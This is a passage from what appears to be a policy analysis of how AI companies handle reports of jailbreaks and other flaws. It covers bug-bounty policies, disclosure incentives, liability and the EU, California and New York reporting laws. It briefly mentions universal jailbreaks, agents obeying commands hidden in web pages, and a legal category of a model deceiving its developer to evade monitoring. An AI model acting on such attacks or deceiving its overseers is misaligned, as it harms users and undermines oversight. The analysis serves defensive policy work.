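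For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Bug bounties are one of six indicators in the Risk Assessment area.

| Developer | Treatment of jailbreak reports | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pays accepted applicants for biological jailbreaks; since July 2026, takes cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, unpaid | C+ |
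| OpenAI | Pays accepted applicants for biological jailbreaks; excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Excludes them from rewards; users can give feedback inside the product | C+ |
| Meta | Excludes them, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | D+ |
| SpaceXAI | Excludes them from its bounty; offers an e-mail address | D− |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2025 | F |

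The grades are a poor measure of bounties alone. Google has the same grade as the two companies that pay for jailbreaks, presumably because of its other testing. The institute praises Meta's bounties for covering catastrophic risks, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta limits its programme to more traditional security problems. Both could be right if Meta pays for security flaws that might lead to a catastrophe but not for dangerous answers.

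Google has given more reasons for its policy on jailbreaks than most companies. Besides the point that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* cites the difficulty of telling whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. This matters because Google pays only the first person to report a problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote another reason, that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but they dispute it because some fixes need only a few examples.

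Google had awarded more than $430,000 for other flaws in its AI products by the time it opened a separate AI reward programme in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. It relies on buttons inside the product for reports of harmful answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but has no place to describe the method that produced it and gets no promise that anyone will act.

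Google's point about duplicates is a good reason not to pay the first person who reports each jailbreak, but it doesn't justify having no monitored address for serious ones. Someone who gets a model to give detailed help with a weapon needs a way to send the method to a specialist, which a thumbs-down button doesn't provide.

The theory fits part of this pattern. It predicts that unravelling starts with the company that has the best news. In Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, attacks succeeded least often against an Anthropic model and most often against a Google one, and Anthropic is the more open of the two about jailbreaks. But this compares only two companies, and Google may believe its stated reasons for being less open.

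### Reputation, customers and rivals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute both companies' silence and their low severity ratings mostly to concern for reputation. This is plausible, but it is an inference, and they have an interest in the answer because Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and the EU's AI Office and could benefit if companies had to accept more outside testing. Their description of the companies' rules does not depend on motives, and anyone can check it against the published policies.

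The institute also has its own interests. Its index grades companies on information sharing, partly by whether they answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore score badly in this area for declining to cooperate with the institute as well as for hiding risks.

Reputation can also be a reason to disclose. Smith notes that managers publish bad news more often than the simple models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Customers may be more likely to believe an AI company that says a rumoured flaw is harmless if it has already admitted several others. But this trust takes years to build and the embarrassment is immediate, so a company about to sell shares or launch a model may prefer silence.

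Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic has justified paying outsiders by arguing that, without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. The company would then lose the chance to fix the flaw and still suffer the harm.

Competition can encourage or discourage disclosure. Smith distinguishes news about one firm from news about a whole market. A company that proves its safeguards are unusually good may take customers from its competitors. But if it reveals that all agents obey commands hidden in web pages, customers may hesitate to buy any agent, including its own. *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* uses this idea to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. Companies may therefore be least willing to publicise flaws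 that many models share, even though those are the flaws competitors most need to hear about.

### Liability for known risks

A company may also worry that a report will become evidence against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may lead companies to leave reports unanswered. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that recording a risk "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". But they give no example of a company ignoring a report for this reason, and an outsider could not tell whether the cause was fear or neglect.

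Companies have a real but limited incentive to leave reports of flaws unread. Suppose a reported flaw has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm for which a court could award $50 million. The victims have a 30 per cent chance of winning if staff never read the report, and a 60 per cent chance if records show that staff knew about the flaw. Repairing the flaw cuts the chance of harm to 1 per cent.

| Company's response | Expected damages under negligence | Expected damages under strict liability |
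|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | $1.5 million | $5 million |
| Reads it but cannot fix the flaw | $3 million | $5 million |
| Reads it and fixes the flaw | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |

Under these made-up figures, a company gains from reading reports if it expects to fix at least 56 per cent of the flaws, leaving aside the cost of repairs. The fear of liability is therefore strongest for flaws that seem impossible to fix. The dispute between Google and its critics matters here too, because a cautious lawyer has more reason to discourage reports of jailbreaks if they take years to fix than if a few examples are enough to fix them.

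Ignoring a report is also a risky way for a company to avoid liability. The tester has a copy of her e-mail, and a victim's lawyer can argue that a careful company would have read it. That argument will become more convincing as reporting channels become more common.

AI companies have reason to think about lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims, including claims that OpenAI's and Google's chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then killed themselves. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of a state bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic lobbied against the bill and that OpenAI later withdrew its support after public criticism. OpenAI's initial support shows that it cared about liability, but not that it ignored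 any reports.

### Fear of government action

The withdrawal of Fable 5 gave companies a new reason to hesitate before writing down anything alarming. The institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw almost the opposite lesson. They think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure after that episode, not because of how severe the risks are. On this view, government action made the company more open. The lasting danger of leaked weapon instructions could also explain the difference.

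The prospect of government action could discourage a company from admitting a flaw, but it could also encourage disclosure, because the consequences may be worse if officials first hear of the flaw from somebody else. A company has good reason to tell officials first, with its own evidence about severity, if it expects outsiders to find and report the same flaw, and more reason to stay silent if it expects nobody else to find it. Independent testers who are free to speak therefore make companies' own reports more likely.

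### What the law requires

Three recent laws require developers of the most advanced models to report certain events to the authorities. All three focus on incidents and don't cover most flaws that testers find before any harm occurs.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that has led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the e-mail assistant sent a payslip to a stranger, lawyers could argue about whether that breached fundamental rights. The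 developer would have no incident to report if a tester had only shown on a dummy account that the assistant could do this.

A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show they comply with the Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

A flaw might also reach the authorities through the risk reports that the code requires. Before releasing a model, signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable, and they must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, includes such updates and a full risk assessment at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. A universal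 jailbreak that unlocked help with weapons could well require an update, but a flaw that leaked one customer's documents probably would not. The developer first decides whether an update is needed, and the public sees at most a summary.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

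Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm: death or injury from the theft of a model or tampering with it, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which can come before any harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. A jailbreak does not fit the fourth kind because a person, rather than the model, gets around the safeguards.

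SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries might mention unfixed flaws. Individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, but each year from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the law resembles the economists' model, in which companies can stay silent but can't lie.

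New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered a critical failure of technical controls if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious universal jailbreak might have qualified before anyone was hurt. The final version, negotiated with the governor, largely adopted California's definitions but set a shorter deadline.

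| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a flaw count before harm? | Not as an incident; a grave one may require an updated risk report | Only if a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke this | Largely as in California |
| Who receives the report? | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
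| How quickly? | 2 to 15 days for incidents, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What does the public see? | At most summaries of risk reports | Anonymised yearly information from 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office |

For early warning, how the laws define a reportable incident matters more than how quickly companies must report it. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but both periods usually start after someone has been hurt. If the laws covered every flaw, however, authorities would receive thousands of reports about minor problems such as rude replies. A narrower rule would be more useful, for example one covering any jailbreak that the company or an independent expert confirms gives substantial new help with a weapon or a major cyberattack.

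Polinsky and Shavell's objection applies to a rule that requires companies to report confirmed jailbreaks, since a company could avoid confirming any by not looking for them. Without a duty to test, the duty to report would fall mainly on companies that already look for flaws. The EU's code partly addresses this by also requiring companies to test their models and give some independent evaluators access.

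### Protection for people who report

Companies find it harder to claim ignorance when outsiders are free to contradict them. In Dye's model, if protected testers cut from 25 to 4 per cent the share of companies that could plausibly know nothing, the score below which companies stay silent would fall from one-third to one-sixth.

Some companies offer safe harbours that protect testers from legal action by the company, but these often leave the company in control of publication. The EU code gives more protection to independent evaluators who receive access under it. If they follow the signatory's rules, it may not retaliate against them or normally block publication for more than 30 business days, though it can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. Ordinary bounty participants don't automatically get this protection. Extending it to everyone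 a company accepts into a testing programme would be a modest change to an existing rule.

SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers. Outside testers are not employees, so they do not get this protection, but the state must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

### Published totals

The totals that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published, such as the number of jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them, cost little to produce, so they lower *c*, the cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model.

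Voluntary disclosure penalises the companies that look hardest for flaws. A developer with 40 confirmed flaws will look worse in a headline than one that took no reports. If every large developer had to publish both its flaw count and its number of testers, journalists could see that the second company had found no flaws because it had no testers.

Companies might improve their reported numbers without improving their products. *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* cites evidence that hospital report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. An AI company could similarly narrow its bounty's scope so that fewer failures count, or rate failures as less severe. A shared definition of what counts as a failure and occasional outside checks would make this harder.

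### Limited liability for prompt action

Lawmakers could remove the penalty for knowing about a flaw. Courts would not treat a report itself as evidence of negligence if the company confirmed it quickly, restricted the product where necessary and told the authorities. In the earlier example, the victims' chance of winning would stay at 30 per cent after the company read the report. The company would then no longer have a reason to avoid reports, because a flaw it could not fix would cost it $1.5 million in expected damages, the same as if it had never looked, and a flaw it fixed would cost only $150,000.

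This protection is much narrower than a general limit on liability. A cap that applied whatever the company did would reduce its liability for ignoring a report as well as the liability it takes on by reading one, which would weaken its incentive to repair anything. The protection would have to depend on prompt disclosure, with dates that a court could check.

Strict liability would also remove the legal penalty for knowing about a flaw, because victims would not have to prove negligence. A company that did not read a report would owe as much as one that read it but could not fix the flaw. In the example, a company would gain $4.5 million by reading a report and fixing the flaw. But victims would still have to prove that a particular model caused their injury, which could be very difficult if the attacker also used search engines and textbooks. And no developer could pay for the worst disasters,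 so developers would bear too little of the expected cost.

Limited liability would probably be easier to pass into law than strict liability because companies would support it, but strict liability would give them a stronger incentive to fix flaws. Neither would help much when a company has no channel for receiving reports, unless limited liability were available only to companies that had one.

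### Customers and insurers who ask questions

Large customers can demand information that the public would misread. A hospital that wants to buy the e-mail assistant could ask how many serious reports are open, how old the oldest one is and whether an outsider has checked the figures. It could also require the company to tell it about any flaw that exposes patients' documents within a few days of confirming the flaw. Because the hospital receives this information in confidence, the company risks less embarrassment and gives attackers less help than it would by publishing it.

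Governments buy a lot of software and could put the same terms in their contracts without passing a law. Many suppliers want these contracts, so a company that refused the terms would have to explain why to one of its most important customers. The terms should reward a working reporting channel rather than a low number of reports, or suppliers would have a reason to find fewer failures.

Insurers have changed product safety in a similar way before. *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* recounts how American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 that tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. The bureau became Underwriters Laboratories. An insurer that covers AI companies could offer lower premiums to those that run a year-round bounty and promptly report serious flaws to it. The insurer would need to guarantee that these reports never void the policy,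 or companies would have another reason to withhold them.

This works only for losses the insurer would have to pay. Leaked documents are a good candidate, because claims would be frequent enough for an insurer to learn which precautions reduce them. A biological attack would be so rare and expensive that an insurer would probably exclude it from the policy, and the insurer would then have no reason to ask about jailbreaks that could lead to one.
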